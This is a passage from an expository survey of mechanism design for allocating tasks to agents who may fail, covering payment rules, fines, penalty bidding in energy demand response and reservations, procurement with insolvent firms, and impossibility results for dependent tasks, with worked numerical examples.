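Dropping the fine would not stop an honest winner from trying. Agent 3 would receive 100 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, so trying would bring it 0.9 × 100 − 60 = 30 on average. Any honest winner would at least break even by trying, because its pV − c is at least h, and so p(V − h) is at least c. The problem is that dropping the fine raises the winner's average payment by (1 − p)h, which is largest for the agents most likely to fail. The increase is 11 for agent 3 and 64.5 for agent 1.

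No set of payments avoids the problem as long as the payer can't charge anyone and pays nothing to agents without a task. Suppose agent 2 is the only rival and offers welfare of 110. The payer should hire a contractor with a cost of 60 and a 0.9 chance of success, but not one with a cost of 30 and a 0.5 chance. The first contractor needs a success payment of at least 66.67 to take the job. Even at that minimum, the second would gain 0.5 × 66.67 − 30 = 3.33 by imitating the first. Paying for failure too would only make imitation more attractive.

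In the first version of their paper, Porter and colleagues make a similar point about agents with no costs. If the payer never charges anyone, such an agent can't lose money by winning the task, so it will always report a probability of 1. They therefore guarantee only that an honest agent will not lose money on average. In the 2008 version, they consider adding a fixed sum to every agent's pay to cover the largest cost it might have, but reject the idea because the payments would be unacceptably high.

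*Matching Tasks to Agents* (Bollini, Castiglioni and Marchesi, 2026) works out what a profit-seeking payer can do without fines. Agents again know their own costs and chances, and the payer can't see effort. But the payer now knows how likely each type of agent is, which SingleTask does not require. When failure pays nothing, an agent's interest in a contract depends only on c/p, the smallest success payment for which it will try. This ratio is 60 for agent 1, 66.67 for agent 3 and 100 for agent 2. The paper proves that, in any mechanism where agents report honestly, a lower ratio never reduces an agent's overall chance of winning. This is why the payer can't favour the reliable contractor over the cheap one in the previous example.

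The payer's profit also depends on p itself, because agents with a low chance of success seldom deliver anything. Bollini and colleagues combine the two in a score for each type, which is the profit that type brings after allowing for the higher pay that more eager types can then demand. The payer gives the task to the agent with the highest positive score. This is the most profitable of the mechanisms in which honesty is each agent's best choice given its beliefs about its rivals, and the payer can earn the same profit with one in which honesty is a dominant strategy.

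A case with one contractor shows the difference between the two goals. Suppose the payer thinks the contractor is equally likely to have agent 1's figures or agent 3's. Without fines, the payer's best plan is to offer 66.67 for success, which both types accept. It then keeps 100.33 on average, compared with 102 if it knew the type. SingleTask would leave it with nothing. Private information can cost the payer far more in other cases. With N agents who each have K possible types, Bollini and colleagues guarantee the payer only 1/(NK) of the profit it could earn with full information, and they show that no guarantee can be much better.

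Some related problems can be solved without fines. *Mechanism Design for Scheduling with Uncertain Execution Time* (Conitzer and Vidali, 2014) studies agents who don't know how long a job will take them. The payments depend on actual running times, are never negative, and give nothing to an agent who fails to finish. Honest reporting and full effort are still an equilibrium. But the payer in this problem wants to minimize expected processing time, and it sees how long each agent worked as well as whether the agent finished.

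### Several independent tasks

SingleTask extends easily to many tasks if the value of completing several is the sum of their separate values. Porter and colleagues call this extension MultipleTask. The payer chooses the assignment with the highest reported welfare. It then pays each agent the expected welfare of everyone else, given that agent's actual results, minus the best the others could have achieved without that agent. The payer predicts the other agents' results from their reports, so no agent's pay depends on whether its rivals told the truth.

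Take the company with two projects worth 300 and 200. Each contractor can attempt either project, or both.

| | First project: cost, chance | Expected welfare | Second project: cost, chance | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor A | 100, 0.8 | 140 | 100, 0.8 | 60 |
| Contractor B | 80, 0.7 | 130 | 90, 0.9 | 90 |

The best assignment gives the first project to contractor A and the second to contractor B. If A dropped out, B would take both projects, and expected welfare would be 130 + 90 = 220. If A takes part and succeeds, the company expects a value of 300 + 180 = 480. Subtracting B's cost of 90 leaves 390, so A receives 390 − 220 = 170. If A fails, the company expects only 180, which leaves 90 after B's cost, so A's payment is 90 − 220 = −130. A's expected gain is

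0.8 × 170 − 0.2 × 130 − 100 = 10.

The second project appears in both parts of the calculation and cancels out, so A gets the same contract that SingleTask would give it for the first project alone, where B's offer of 130 sets the price. Likewise, A's offer of 60 sets the price of the second project. B receives 140 if that project succeeds and pays 60 if it fails, and its expected gain is 30. The company keeps 130 + 60 = 190 whether or not the projects succeed.

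With several projects, the proofs apply to each one separately. The difference between the payments for success and failure on each project equals its value to the company, so a contractor tries each one exactly when the expected value of the attempt is at least its cost. The projects can't be treated separately when they are worth more together than apart, or when one can start only after another has succeeded.

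The example also shows how much risk honest agents bear. Contractor A gains 10 on average but has a one-in-five chance of losing 230, the fine of 130 plus its attempt cost of 100. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that the fine may be undesirable and say they do not know how to minimize the agents' risk.

A profit-seeking payer that cannot impose fines faces a harder problem when there are several tasks, even if the tasks' values add up. Bollini and colleagues let each agent take at most one task. Each agent has a different cost-to-chance ratio for each task, so the payer can no longer rank an agent's possible types on a single scale. In one example with two agents and two tasks, no mechanism is the most profitable, because the payer can always earn slightly more by making some assignments rarer while raising their success payments.

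### When a chance of success is not worth its average

Each of these proofs assumes that an uncertain task is worth its expected value, so a 90% chance of completing a task worth 210 is worth 189. In *Fault Tolerant Mechanism Design for General Task Allocation*, Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings (2016) study how far payments of this kind can work without that assumption. In their model, participants may care about tasks assigned to others as well as their own, and each participant's valuation depends on the assignment and on everyone's chances of success.

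They call a valuation v multilinear if, for every agent j and with the other agents' chances held fixed,

v(pⱼ) = pⱼ · v(1) + (1 − pⱼ) · v(0).

In words, the value when agent j might succeed is the average of the value when j certainly succeeds and the value when j certainly fails, weighted by the probability of each. A valuation can meet this condition without being a simple sum. If a parcel worth 1 arrives only when two carriers both succeed, its expected value is p₁p₂, which is multilinear. The valuation p₁² does not meet the condition, because at p₁ = 0.5 it equals 0.25, while the average of its values under certain success and certain failure is 0.5.

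Zhao and colleagues prove that these payments make honesty an equilibrium for all possible types if and only if every valuation is multilinear. The proof that multilinearity is sufficient follows the earlier one. The agent receives the welfare the others would have if its actual result, success or failure, had been certain, minus an amount it cannot influence. If valuations are multilinear, the average payment is the others' expected welfare minus that amount. The agent's expected utility is then total expected welfare minus the same amount, so it wants the payer to have the true figures.

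An example shows the other direction. Suppose the payer dislikes unreliable contractors and values a chance p of completion at 210p² instead of 210p. Let agent 3's cost be 65. Hiring agent 3 yields 210 × 0.81 − 65 = 105.1, so the payer should choose agent 2, which yields 110. But payments depend on results, and a completed task is still worth 210. If agent 3 claims to be certain of success, it wins the task, receives 100 if it succeeds and pays 110 if it fails. Its expected profit is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 110 − 65 = 14. It gains from lying because its average payment reflects a value of 0.9 × 210 = 189, while the payer values its 90% chance at only 170.1.

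The general proof uses the same gap. If someone's valuation is not multilinear, the average payment to some agent differs from the welfare it should reflect, and the difference varies between assignments. Zhao and colleagues then choose that agent's own values so that one assignment has slightly higher welfare but another gives the agent higher utility, and the agent will misreport to get the second. The theorem covers all possible types, so honesty may still be best in particular cases. In one example they give, a parcel's value depends on the square of a carrier's chance of success and nobody gains by lying.

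The theorem also applies only to this family of payments, and other payments can sometimes do better. In the example, if the agent reports a chance of success r, the payer could pay 420r − 210r² for success and −210r² for failure, and subtract the 110 in both cases. Before that subtraction, an agent with a true chance p expects 420rp − 210r². This is highest when r equals p, and it then equals 210p², the payer's own valuation. Agent 3 would expect to lose 4.9 if it won with a truthful report and more if it won with a false one, so it would leave the task to agent 2.

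*Efficient Task Collaboration with Execution Uncertainty* (Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings, 2015), an earlier version of the work, notes that people are often risk-averse or risk-seeking rather than risk-neutral. For example, a traveller with a flight to catch doesn't want an unreliable taxi, while researchers willingly attempt open problems they will probably not solve.

Zhao and colleagues' condition concerns how people value completed tasks. Their model adds payments to these values, so it assumes that nobody minds variation in pay. Agents who do mind it are a separate problem. Suppose agent 3 in the original example weighs losses three times as heavily as gains. It then values a 90% chance of gaining 40 and a 10% chance of losing 170 at 36 − 51 = −15. Agent 3 will refuse the contract or understate its chance of success to avoid winning, and the task will go to agent 2, although agent 3 would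 produce more.

Even with multilinear valuations, people who care about one another's tasks may not want to take part. Zhao and colleagues show that the mechanism guarantees everyone a non-negative expected utility if and only if people without a task of their own never lose from what others do. This condition fails, for example, when a resident with no task dislikes a new railway station. If the payer would build the station whether or not the resident takes part, the mechanism pays the resident no compensation, and the resident is worse off.

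### Agents who misjudge their own chances

Truthful mechanisms get agents to report what they believe, which helps the payer only if those beliefs are roughly right. If agent 1 wrongly believed it could not fail, it would report a probability of 1 and expect to gain 51, but would lose 54 on average. The fine would not prevent this mistake, because the agent would not expect to pay it.

*MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) tested whether AI models can predict their own performance well enough to bid for work. Before each of 93 software repairs, six models estimated their chance of success and the number of tokens they would use. The models succeeded at similar rates, between 75% and 81%, but their average estimates of their chance of success ranged from 61% to 93%. Most also greatly underestimated their token use.

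Fradkin and Krishnan then turned these estimates into bids in simulated auctions with a $2 fine for failure. Each model competed alone against a random price limit between $0 and $1. Its bid was the success payment at which it would expect to break even:

(token cost + 2(1 − p)) / p.

The fine makes this bid very sensitive to p. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2 both succeeded 80.6% of the time, so each should have bid about $0.48, ignoring token costs. Gemini's average estimate of p was 92.9%, which implies a bid of only $0.15, and it won 85% of its auctions. GPT-5.2's average estimate was 63.2%, which implies a bid of $1.16, more than the highest possible limit, and it won only 5%. GPT-5.2 earned less than a cent per task, but would have earned 39 cents if it had known exactly which repairs it could complete.

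Fradkin and Krishnan also gave each model a summary of its record on the other repairs. This raised the average estimate across all six models from 73% to 81%, close to the true success rate of 79%. But average profit hardly changed, from 8.5 to 8.2 cents per task. The estimates still did not predict well enough which particular repairs each model would complete.

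## Penalties for failure, and choosing agents by the penalty they will accept

In SingleTask, agents report both a cost and a chance of success. In a simpler procedure, each agent reports only the largest fine it would accept for failing. Reliable agents can accept a large fine because they seldom have to pay it, so the payer can use these reports to help identify them.

Ma, Robu and colleagues, in *Incentivizing Reliability in Demand-Side Response* (2016), developed this idea for electricity grids. A grid operator must keep supply and demand in exact balance, and when supply runs short it can pay customers such as factories to use less power for a while, which engineers call demand response. Each agent in the model can cut its use by one unit, but it must first prepare at an attempt cost of c, which the payer cannot observe. A prepared agent then finds with probability p that it can cut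 its use, and doing so costs it a further v. It earns R if it responds and pays a penalty of t if it does not. R is the same for every agent, but t can differ between agents.

### The largest acceptable penalty

An agent that prepares, and responds whenever it can, expects to gain

p(R − v) − (1 − p)t − c.

Setting this to zero and solving for t gives the largest penalty the agent will accept:

z = (p(R − v) − c)/(1 − p).

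The numerator is the agent's expected gain without a penalty, and the denominator is its chance of paying one. In the paper's example, R is 6, and c and v are both 1 for all three agents.

| Agent | Chance of being able to respond | Expected gain without a penalty | Largest acceptable penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 3.5 | 35 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2 | 5 |

Agent 1's expected gain without a penalty is less than twice agent 3's, but it accepts a penalty seven times as large because it is only a quarter as likely to have to pay it.

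### Selecting agents and setting their penalties

The payer wants to reach a target reduction with at least a given probability, while asking as few agents as possible to prepare. It ranks the agents by z and selects from the top until the probability is high enough. If it needs a reduction of one unit with a probability of at least 0.75, agent 1 alone is enough.

To set agent 1's penalty, the payer works out whom it would have selected without agent 1. Agent 2 alone falls short, so the payer would have added agent 3, and the probability that at least one of them can respond is 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.88. The lower of their limits is 5, so the penalty is 5. Agent 1 expects to gain 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 − 1 = 3.

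As in a second-price auction, agent 1's report affects whether it wins but not the size of its penalty, so honest reporting is a dominant strategy.

A selected agent also has good reason to prepare. Its penalty is never above its limit, so it at least breaks even on average if it prepares, whereas it pays the penalty for certain if it does nothing. Agent 1 expects to gain 3 if it prepares and loses 5 if it does not. If it prepares and finds that it can respond, it gains 5 after the cost v by responding and loses 5 by refusing.

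The payer can run the procedure without asking for costs or probabilities at all. An agent's expected gain without a penalty cannot exceed pR, so z(1 − p) is at most pR, which rearranges to

p ≥ z/(z + R).

Bidding their true limits is again a dominant strategy for the agents. If they do so, the payer can infer that the three agents respond with probabilities of at least 0.85, 0.58 and 0.45. These estimates are cautious because they treat c and v as zero. If the payer needed a probability of 0.9, it would select a second agent, although agent 1 alone would have been enough.

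The agents who accept the largest penalties are not always the most reliable, because z also depends on costs. Suppose a fourth agent can respond with probability 0.8 but has a response cost of 3. Its limit is (0.8 × 3 − 1)/0.2 = 7, below agent 2's. Raising the reward to 10 reverses the order, because the limits become 23 for the fourth agent and 17.7 for agent 2. A higher reward helps the payer find reliable agents, but it also raises the total bill.

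Ma and colleagues simulated this with 500 agents whose costs and reliability varied at random, a target of 100 units and a reward of 10. The number selected was close to the minimum a payer with full information would need. Using a single bid from each agent added about ten agents and typically raised the cost by 5 to 10 per cent.

### Buying responses at the last minute

The grid could instead wait for a shortage and hold a spot auction. It would buy from the agents that ask the lowest prices and pay them all the lowest losing price, up to a ceiling. But agents must decide whether to prepare before they know if the grid will buy from them.

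To meet its target almost every time, the grid needs some agents to prepare as reserves. The most expensive reserve makes a sale only when so many other agents fail that the grid needs it. If the grid must meet its target with probability τ, this happens in roughly 1 − τ of shortages, so the ceiling must be at least about v + c/(p(1 − τ)). In the simulated comparison, c was 2 and p was 0.8, so a target of 99.9 per cent requires a ceiling above 2,500, which the grid very rarely pays. Across a million simulated runs, Ma and colleagues found that penalties led to a lower average cost and a far smaller spread of costs than the auction.

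The size of this gap depends on the assumption that an unlucky agent cannot respond at any price. *Generalizing Demand Response Through Reward Bidding* (Ma, Parkes and Robu, 2017) also lets response costs vary continuously. In that case the spot auction needed a ceiling of only 5.76, not an enormous prize, to meet the same 99.9 per cent target. The paper's own mechanism offered an average reward of about 3.02, with a penalty of 1, and its cost was still lower on average and varied less.

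### What the agent risks and what the payer gains

Agent 1 has a nine in ten chance of gaining 4 and a one in ten chance of losing 6, which is the penalty plus its preparation cost. The penalty lowers its average gain from 3.5 to 3. Agent 1 risks much less than the winner in the SingleTask example, which had a one in ten chance of losing 170.

The payer gains much more than the agent gives up. Without penalties, all three agents would want the contract and the payer could not tell them apart. An agent picked at random can respond with probability 0.73, just short of the 0.75 target, so the payer would need two. It would then pay an average of 8.8 in rewards, compared with 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 5 = 4.9 for agent 1 alone. The random pair would be slightly more reliable (94 per cent, compared with 90), but a second agent would also have to prepare.

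Penalties work well with these figures partly because agent 1 rarely fails. With the same costs and reward, an agent with a 0.3 chance of responding would accept a penalty of at most 0.71. The payer would have to raise the reward substantially for such agents to accept a large penalty.

As under SingleTask, a reliable agent that dislikes losses may not be chosen. If agent 1 weighed losses three times as heavily as gains, its limit would fall from 35 to 11, and it would only narrowly outbid agent 2.

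### When pay affects how often agents respond

In the 2017 model, a prepared agent learns its response cost only when the shortage comes. It then responds if the cost is no more than the payment difference, r + t, where r is its reward and t is the penalty for not responding. A higher penalty therefore makes the agent more reliable, unless it exceeds the largest penalty the agent will accept, in which case the agent refuses the contract and does not respond at all. The payer wants to set the penalty high but below that limit. It cannot do so without using the agent's own report, which would give the agent a reason to lie.

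Ma and colleagues therefore fix the penalty and have agents compete on the reward they need. A higher reward never makes an agent less likely to accept or respond. In one example, the penalty is 1 and the payer needs one unit with probability 0.9. The first agent pays 2 to prepare, and its response cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. The smallest reward it will accept is 5.93. The second agent pays 1 to prepare, and its response cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. The smallest reward it will accept is 7.94.

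At a reward of 6.2, only the first agent accepts, and it responds whenever its cost is at most 7.2, which is 90 per cent of the time. Without that agent, the payer would have to offer the second agent 17 to get the same reliability. The payer therefore sets the first agent's reward at 17, so that the agent's own report does not affect its pay. The first agent then always responds and gains 17 − 4 − 2 = 11 on average. This is an expensive way to get honest reports when there is only one rival, but in a large market, losing one agent hardly changes the reward the payer needs to offer.

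The same procedure works when agents choose how thoroughly to prepare. Suppose an agent can spend 1 for a 0.5 chance of being able to respond, or 4 for a 0.9 chance. Responding costs it 2, and the penalty is again 1. The agent declines if the reward is below 5, spends 1 on preparation if the reward is between 5 and 8.5, and spends 4 if the reward is higher.

### Penalties for unused reservations

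People often reserve rooms, laboratory equipment or places in a class and then do not use them. A fixed no-show penalty can be too small to change this, or so large that it discourages people from reserving at all. *Contingent Payment Mechanisms for Resource Utilization* (Ma, Meir and colleagues, 2018) describes an auction in which people bid the largest no-show penalty they would accept. The highest bidder gets the reservation free and pays the second-highest bid only if they do not use it.

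A penalty with no upper limit can make people turn up even when doing so costs them more than it benefits others. If others gain W when someone uses the slot, the penalty should be at most W. People willing to accept a penalty of W then compete by also offering money up front.

In an example with W = 50, the first person has a 20 per cent chance of gaining 100 from the slot, and otherwise would not use it without a penalty for staying away. The second has a 40 per cent chance of gaining 40, a 40 per cent chance of losing 10 by turning up, and a 20 per cent chance of being unable to come. In an ordinary second-price auction they bid 20 and 16, so the first person wins. The slot is used 20 per cent of the time, and total welfare is 30.

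With penalty bids, the first person accepts at most 30, while the second accepts the full 50 and would pay 2 up front. The second person wins and faces a penalty of 30, so turning up is worthwhile even at a loss of 10. Use rises to 80 per cent and welfare to 52. Ma and colleagues prove that penalty bidding never gives lower use or welfare than the second-price auction. An organiser could do better still by auctioning the slot and paying the winner W for using it, but might lose money.

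Penalties can also help people who expect their own resolve to weaken. *Penalty Bidding Mechanisms for Allocating Resources and Overcoming Present Bias* (Ma, Meir and colleagues, 2020) studies people who give too little weight to future benefits when they have to act. One person has a 0.8 probability of being able to attend an exercise class, which has a cost of 10 on the day and a benefit of 16 later. On the day, they give the benefit half its weight, so attending feels like a loss of 2, and they will stay at home unless the penalty for missing the class is at least 2. If they know this in advance, they will bid nothing in a second-price auction for a reservation with no penalty, but they will accept a reservation with a penalty of up to 0.8 × 6/0.2 = 24.

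A rival who can attend half the time, and would do so without a penalty, accepts a penalty of at most 4. The first person therefore wins and then chooses a penalty of 4 or more. The option to choose a higher penalty matters because, if the rival had bid 1, a penalty of 1 would have been too small to get the winner to the class. Choosing 4 raises attendance from 50 to 80 per cent and welfare from 2 to 4.8 compared with the second-price auction.

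People who do not recognise their own bias can lose money. If the rival bid 1 and the first person wrongly expected to act sensibly on the day, the first person would choose the smallest penalty, never attend and always pay it.

### Fixing the penalty and bidding for an advance payment

In *Contract Design for Energy Demand Response* (Meir, Ma and Robu, 2017), each contract states a promised reduction in energy use and the penalty for missing it. Each agent bids the advance payment it would need to accept a contract. The payer takes the cheapest set of bids that covers its target and sets the payments by the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, so agents do best by bidding their true expected cost.

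Suppose three customers can each save 100 kilowatt-hours without spending anything, with probabilities of 1, 0.9 and 0.7. If the penalty is $50, they bid $0, $5 and $15. To save 200 kilowatt-hours, the payer selects the first two and gives each $15 in advance. It expects to get $5 back in penalties, so its expected cost is $25.

A customer that can improve its reliability chooses the investment that minimises its total cost. If the third customer could raise its probability from 0.7 to 0.9 by spending $4, its expected cost would fall from $15 to $4 + $5 = $9. It would invest and bid $9, and the payer would not need to know how it became more reliable.

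The bids also give an upper bound on the chance of missing the target. Each bid is at least the penalty multiplied by that agent's chance of failure, and the payer can miss its target only if a winning agent fails. The chance of missing the target is therefore at most the sum of the winning bids divided by the penalty. In the example this bound is 5/50, or 10 per cent, which equals the actual chance.

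Meir and colleagues compare their design with a Southern California Edison scheme that paid a fixed $0.50 per kilowatt-hour if the reduction was between 50 and 150 per cent of the customer's bid. Only 12 per cent of registered customers submitted any bids in 2012–13. Under this scheme, all three customers in the example would offer 100 kilowatt-hours, so the company could not tell which was reliable. Choosing two at random would cost it $86.67 on average and miss the target 26 per cent of the time.

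In larger simulations, the new design performed better when many customers competed. With few customers and unchanged contract terms, both schemes selected everyone with low enough costs and performed equally well. The new design could then do better by offering more for reductions, but this also required higher penalties. If the advance payment exceeds the largest possible penalty, customers can profit from contracts they do not intend to keep.

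### Agents who cannot pay

A promise to pay a penalty reveals reliability only if the agent will have to pay it after failing. Suppose agent 3 in the first example has no money and cannot be made to pay. It expects to gain 2 whatever penalty it accepts, so it can bid 1,000 and beat agent 1. The formula would then put its reliability above 99 per cent, when it is 60 per cent.

The same problem arises in auctions for construction contracts. *Limited Liability and Mechanism Design in Procurement* (Burguet, Ganuza and Hauk, 2009) models firms that all face the same uncertain cost but have different assets, which only they know. Suppose the cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200. At a price of 100, a firm with assets of 100 can absorb any loss and breaks even on average, so it would refuse any lower price. A firm with no assets keeps the profit if the cost is below the price and goes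 bankrupt if it is above, so it gains 25 on average. At a price of 60 it would still gain 9 on average, although it would default 70 per cent of the time.

Redesigning the auction cannot reverse this bias toward weak firms. Burguet and colleagues prove that a poorer firm is always at least as likely to win as a richer one if firms report honestly and only the winner receives or makes payments. A poorer firm loses less when costs are high, so it will accept any price cut that a richer firm would accept for a better chance of winning.

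If defaults are very costly, the payer does best to post a price and choose a firm at random. Even when default adds no cost, choosing the lowest bidder can be a mistake. In an example with two bidders, 80 per cent of firms had high assets, 10 per cent had moderate assets and 10 per cent had none. Treating the two richer groups alike reduced the firms' expected rents by 40 per cent, because a firm with no assets gained less by posing as one with moderate assets. When 80 per cent of firms had no assets, a similar change raised rents by about 6 per cent.

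### Penalties larger than the payer's loss

Firms that can pay the penalty may still have good reason to leave a project, such as an unexpected rise in costs. The efficient penalty is again the payer's loss, V, but *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms* (Chillemi and Mezzetti, 2013) shows that a profit-seeking payer will often demand a larger one.

In the model, a contractor must spend a private amount k on whatever project it takes. If it finishes the payer's project, a low k gives it no advantage over its rivals, because it would have spent the same amount elsewhere. If it quits, it wastes k, so contractors with a low k have an advantage. A larger penalty makes quitting rarer and so reduces the rent they can earn from that advantage.

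If k is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 40, the best penalty for a contractor with k = 20 is V + 20, provided that quitting is still sometimes worthwhile. When V is 210, the penalty is 230, so that contractor will finish even at a cost of 225 in expenses and lost opportunities, which wastes 15. Chillemi and Mezzetti note that courts in common-law countries usually refuse to enforce penalties above the payer's expected loss. Their refusal can prevent such waste, but it leaves contractors with more money, including when the payer is a public body.

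### Deposits, bonds and audits

A payer can collect the penalty in advance and return it after success. Ma and colleagues mention a similar rule for a university site visit, which charged $15 to anyone who reserved a place and did not appear. A deposit makes a penalty bid credible again because an agent must have the money to make the promise, but it also excludes reliable agents who lack cash. In the first demand-response example, agent 1 would need 5 for the deposit as well as 1 for preparation.

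A contractor can instead buy a surety bond, under which a third party, the guarantor, covers some of the payer's loss if the contractor defaults. The guarantor therefore has a reason to check whether the contractor can finish the job. Calveras and colleagues (2004), as reported by Burguet and colleagues, found that such bonds reduce, and sometimes eliminate, abnormally low bids.

The payer can also check bidders itself. *Optimal procurement auctions with audit* (Chillemi and Galavotti, 2025) studies auctions in which the payer audits the lowest bidder and moves to the next one if the answers are unsatisfactory. It identifies conditions under which this procedure is best when firms with cheaper technology are more likely to default.

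Where such safeguards are weak, increasing the penalty can favor firms that cannot pay it. A firm with assets of 50 will bid the same whether the penalty is 100 or 200, because it can lose only what it has, while a firm that can pay must raise its price. *Pay for Performance in Procurement* (Ganuza, Gómez and Hanazono, 2023) finds that stronger incentives can therefore select contractors that are both less solvent and less efficient, so a payer may do better with weaker incentives.

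## Tasks that depend on one another

The company with two projects could buy each one separately because each had its own value. Other tasks are valuable only together. For example, a shipper gains nothing from a parcel that travels only half of its route.

Porter and colleagues give an example with two tasks, A and B, which are worth 3 to the payer if both are completed and nothing otherwise. Agent 1 is certain to complete A at no cost, and agent 2 is certain to do the same for B. Neither could do the other's task except at a very high cost. Under MultipleTask, the payment rule for several independent tasks, agent 1 receives 3 because its participation raises the others' total value from 0 to 3. Agent 2 receives 3 for the same reason, so the payer spends 6 on a project worth 3.

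The payer loses money because each agent is indispensable. If one rival could do A for 0.5 and another could do B for 0.5, the others would reach a welfare of 2.5 without agent 1, and agent 1's pay would fall to 0.5. Agent 2's pay would also be 0.5, so the payer would pay 1 in total and keep 2.

The payer is also safer when tasks can replace each other. Suppose two agents can each look for a repair at no cost, and each has an even chance of finding one. One repair is worth 3, and a second adds nothing. Hiring both agents is worth 2.25 on average and hiring one is worth 1.5, so each agent adds only 0.75. MultipleTask pays each agent 1.5 for success and nothing for failure, and the payer keeps 0.75 on average.

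### Why no payment rule avoids the loss

Porter and colleagues prove that no mechanism for tasks with a joint value can always meet four conditions: honesty is a dominant strategy, honest agents never expect a loss, the payer never expects a loss when everyone is honest, and the assignment maximizes expected welfare. The proof uses the same project, but each agent's cost is now either 0 or 2, and only the agent knows which.

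1. Suppose agent 1's cost is 2 and agent 2's is 0. The project adds 3 − 2 = 1 to welfare, so it should go ahead. Agent 1 will take part only if it receives at least 2.
2. Now suppose agent 1's cost is 0. It could claim a cost of 2, and the project would go ahead exactly as before. To make honesty at least as good, the payer must give it at least 2 for an honest report too.
3. The same argument applies to agent 2. When both costs are 0, the payer therefore spends at least 4 on a project worth 3.

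The result extends to any larger number of agents and tasks, because one can add agents who always fail and tasks that are worth nothing. It also holds if the first condition is weakened to ex post truthfulness, because the other agent is honest at every step of the proof.

If the payer can bear the loss, MultipleTask still meets the other three conditions, because it ties each agent's utility to total welfare whatever form the payer's value takes. A government that wants a railway built might accept the loss, but a company probably would not.

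A payer that cannot bear the loss could give up efficiency instead. For example, it could offer each agent 1.5 and go ahead only if both accept. No agent gains by lying and the payer never loses money, but the project does not go ahead when the costs are 2 and 0, which loses 1 in welfare.

### When one task must wait for another

A carrier on the second leg of a route can start only if the parcel survives the first. If the parcel is lost, the second carrier does not incur the cost of an attempt. The second carrier's expected cost therefore depends on the first carrier's true reliability, which the second carrier may not know.

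MultipleTask protects agents from each other's lies when tasks are independent, but not when tasks come in sequence. For example, a false report about the first leg of a delivery can leave the second carrier with no work.

Porter and colleagues prove that the four conditions then conflict even if the payer's value is a simple sum. In their example, completing the second leg is worth 5 and completing the first alone is worth nothing. Agent 1 can do the first leg for 2 and the second for 1. Agent 2 claims that it can do the first leg for 1, but it always fails. The payer believes the claim and assigns the first leg to agent 2 and the second to agent 1, for an apparent welfare of 3, but agent 2 fails and the parcel never reaches agent 1.

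The payer cannot compensate agent 1 for this, because an agent in the same position that couldn't do the second leg would then falsely claim that it could, and earn money by waiting for a parcel that never comes. The payer also has no money to reward that agent for admitting the truth, since after the admission nobody gets any work, the payer earns nothing, and it cannot charge agent 2.

Agent 1 therefore gains at most 0 by being honest. If it instead claims that the first leg costs 0 and the second costs 4, the payer assigns it both legs and must pay it at least 4, because those could be its true costs. The two legs really cost agent 1 only 3 in total, so it gains at least 1 by lying.

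Allowing the payer to lose money does not solve the problem if the payer's value also has a joint component. Porter and colleagues prove in their third impossibility theorem that honesty in dominant strategies, participation by honest agents and efficiency are then incompatible. For example, suppose delivery is worth 3. Agent 2 can carry the parcel the whole way at a cost of 2, or only the second leg at a cost of 1. Only agent 1 can do the first leg, and it claims it can do so at no cost and without fail. Using both agents seems better, since it yields 2 after costs instead of 1.

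If agent 2 receives 3 on delivery, it gains 2 from the shared route when agent 1 told the truth and nothing when agent 1 lied. It gains 1 from the direct route either way. So if agent 1 lied, agent 2 does better by exaggerating the cost of the second leg. Paying agent 2 when the parcel never reaches it would keep it honest only if the payment equalled 3 minus the cost agent 2 avoided, and only agent 2 knows that cost.

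### Paying for what actually happened

Porter and colleagues therefore settle for ex post truthfulness, where honesty is each agent's best strategy as long as the others are honest too. Their mechanism, Ex-Post-MultipleTask, bases payments on which tasks were actually completed. Each agent receives the value of the completed tasks, minus the costs the other agents reported for the tasks those agents attempted, minus the best expected welfare available without that agent.

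They illustrate it with a parcel worth 20 on arrival. Agent 1 owns a direct road that succeeds with probability 0.1. It also owns the first leg of another route, and agent 2 owns the second. Each leg succeeds with probability 0.5, and every attempt costs 1. The payer can choose one route or neither. The direct road yields 0.1 × 20 − 1 = 1. (The paper prints 0.2 instead of 0.1 here, but its answer of 1 is right.) The route with two legs yields

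0.25 × 20 − 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 3.5,

because the second attempt takes place only half the time. The payer chooses this route. Without agent 2 the best available welfare would be 1, and without agent 1 it would be zero. The payments are as follows.

| Result | Probability | Pay to agent 1 | Pay to agent 2 | Payer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First leg fails | 0.5 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Second leg fails | 0.25 | −1 | −2 | 3 |
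| Parcel arrives | 0.25 | 19 | 18 | −17 |

After attempt costs, agent 1 expects to gain 3.5 and agent 2 expects to gain 2.5, which are the amounts by which each raises expected welfare. These gains total 6, but the route produces only 3.5, so the payer loses 2.5 on average. The payer also has a strong reason to hope that the parcel gets lost.

Agent 2 pays 2 whenever agent 1 fails, even though agent 2 never gets to try. If the first leg were hopeless and agent 1 had reported 0.5, agent 2 would be certain to lose 2. Agent 2 would do better to report its own chance of success as zero, so that the payer chose the direct road. Agent 1 would have no selfish reason to lie in this way, because it would give up the gain of 1 from the direct road, but it would do agent 2 the same harm if it were sincerely overconfident.

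Porter and colleagues can remove the payer's losses only by assuming that it can verify the agents' costs afterwards and reimburse them.

### Whether agents would skip a task in the chain

In the parcel example, neither agent gains by accepting its leg and not trying. Agent 1 expects 3.5 if it tries and 0 if it does not. Once the parcel reaches agent 2, that agent expects 0.5 × 18 − 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 7 if it tries and −2 if it does not.

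Porter and colleagues nevertheless leave deliberate failure open here, because an agent that fails early can avoid the cost of its later tasks.

For a single route this is not a problem, because the payments still tie each agent's utility to total welfare. Stopping partway delivers nothing and so produces no value, and the payer would have chosen the route only if finishing it was worth the remaining cost at every stage. A false report cannot help either, because at best it leads to another complete route that the payer could have chosen anyway.

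The gap exists when the best decision about one task depends on how another turned out. Suppose A and B are worth 30 if both are completed and nothing otherwise. Agent 1 can attempt A at a cost of 1, with a 0.1 chance of success, and agent 2 can complete B for certain at a cost of 5. Nothing prevents agent 2 from doing B after A has failed, so the mechanism counts the cost of B whether or not A succeeds. The project's expected value is then 3 − 1 − 5 = −3, and the payer assigns neither task.

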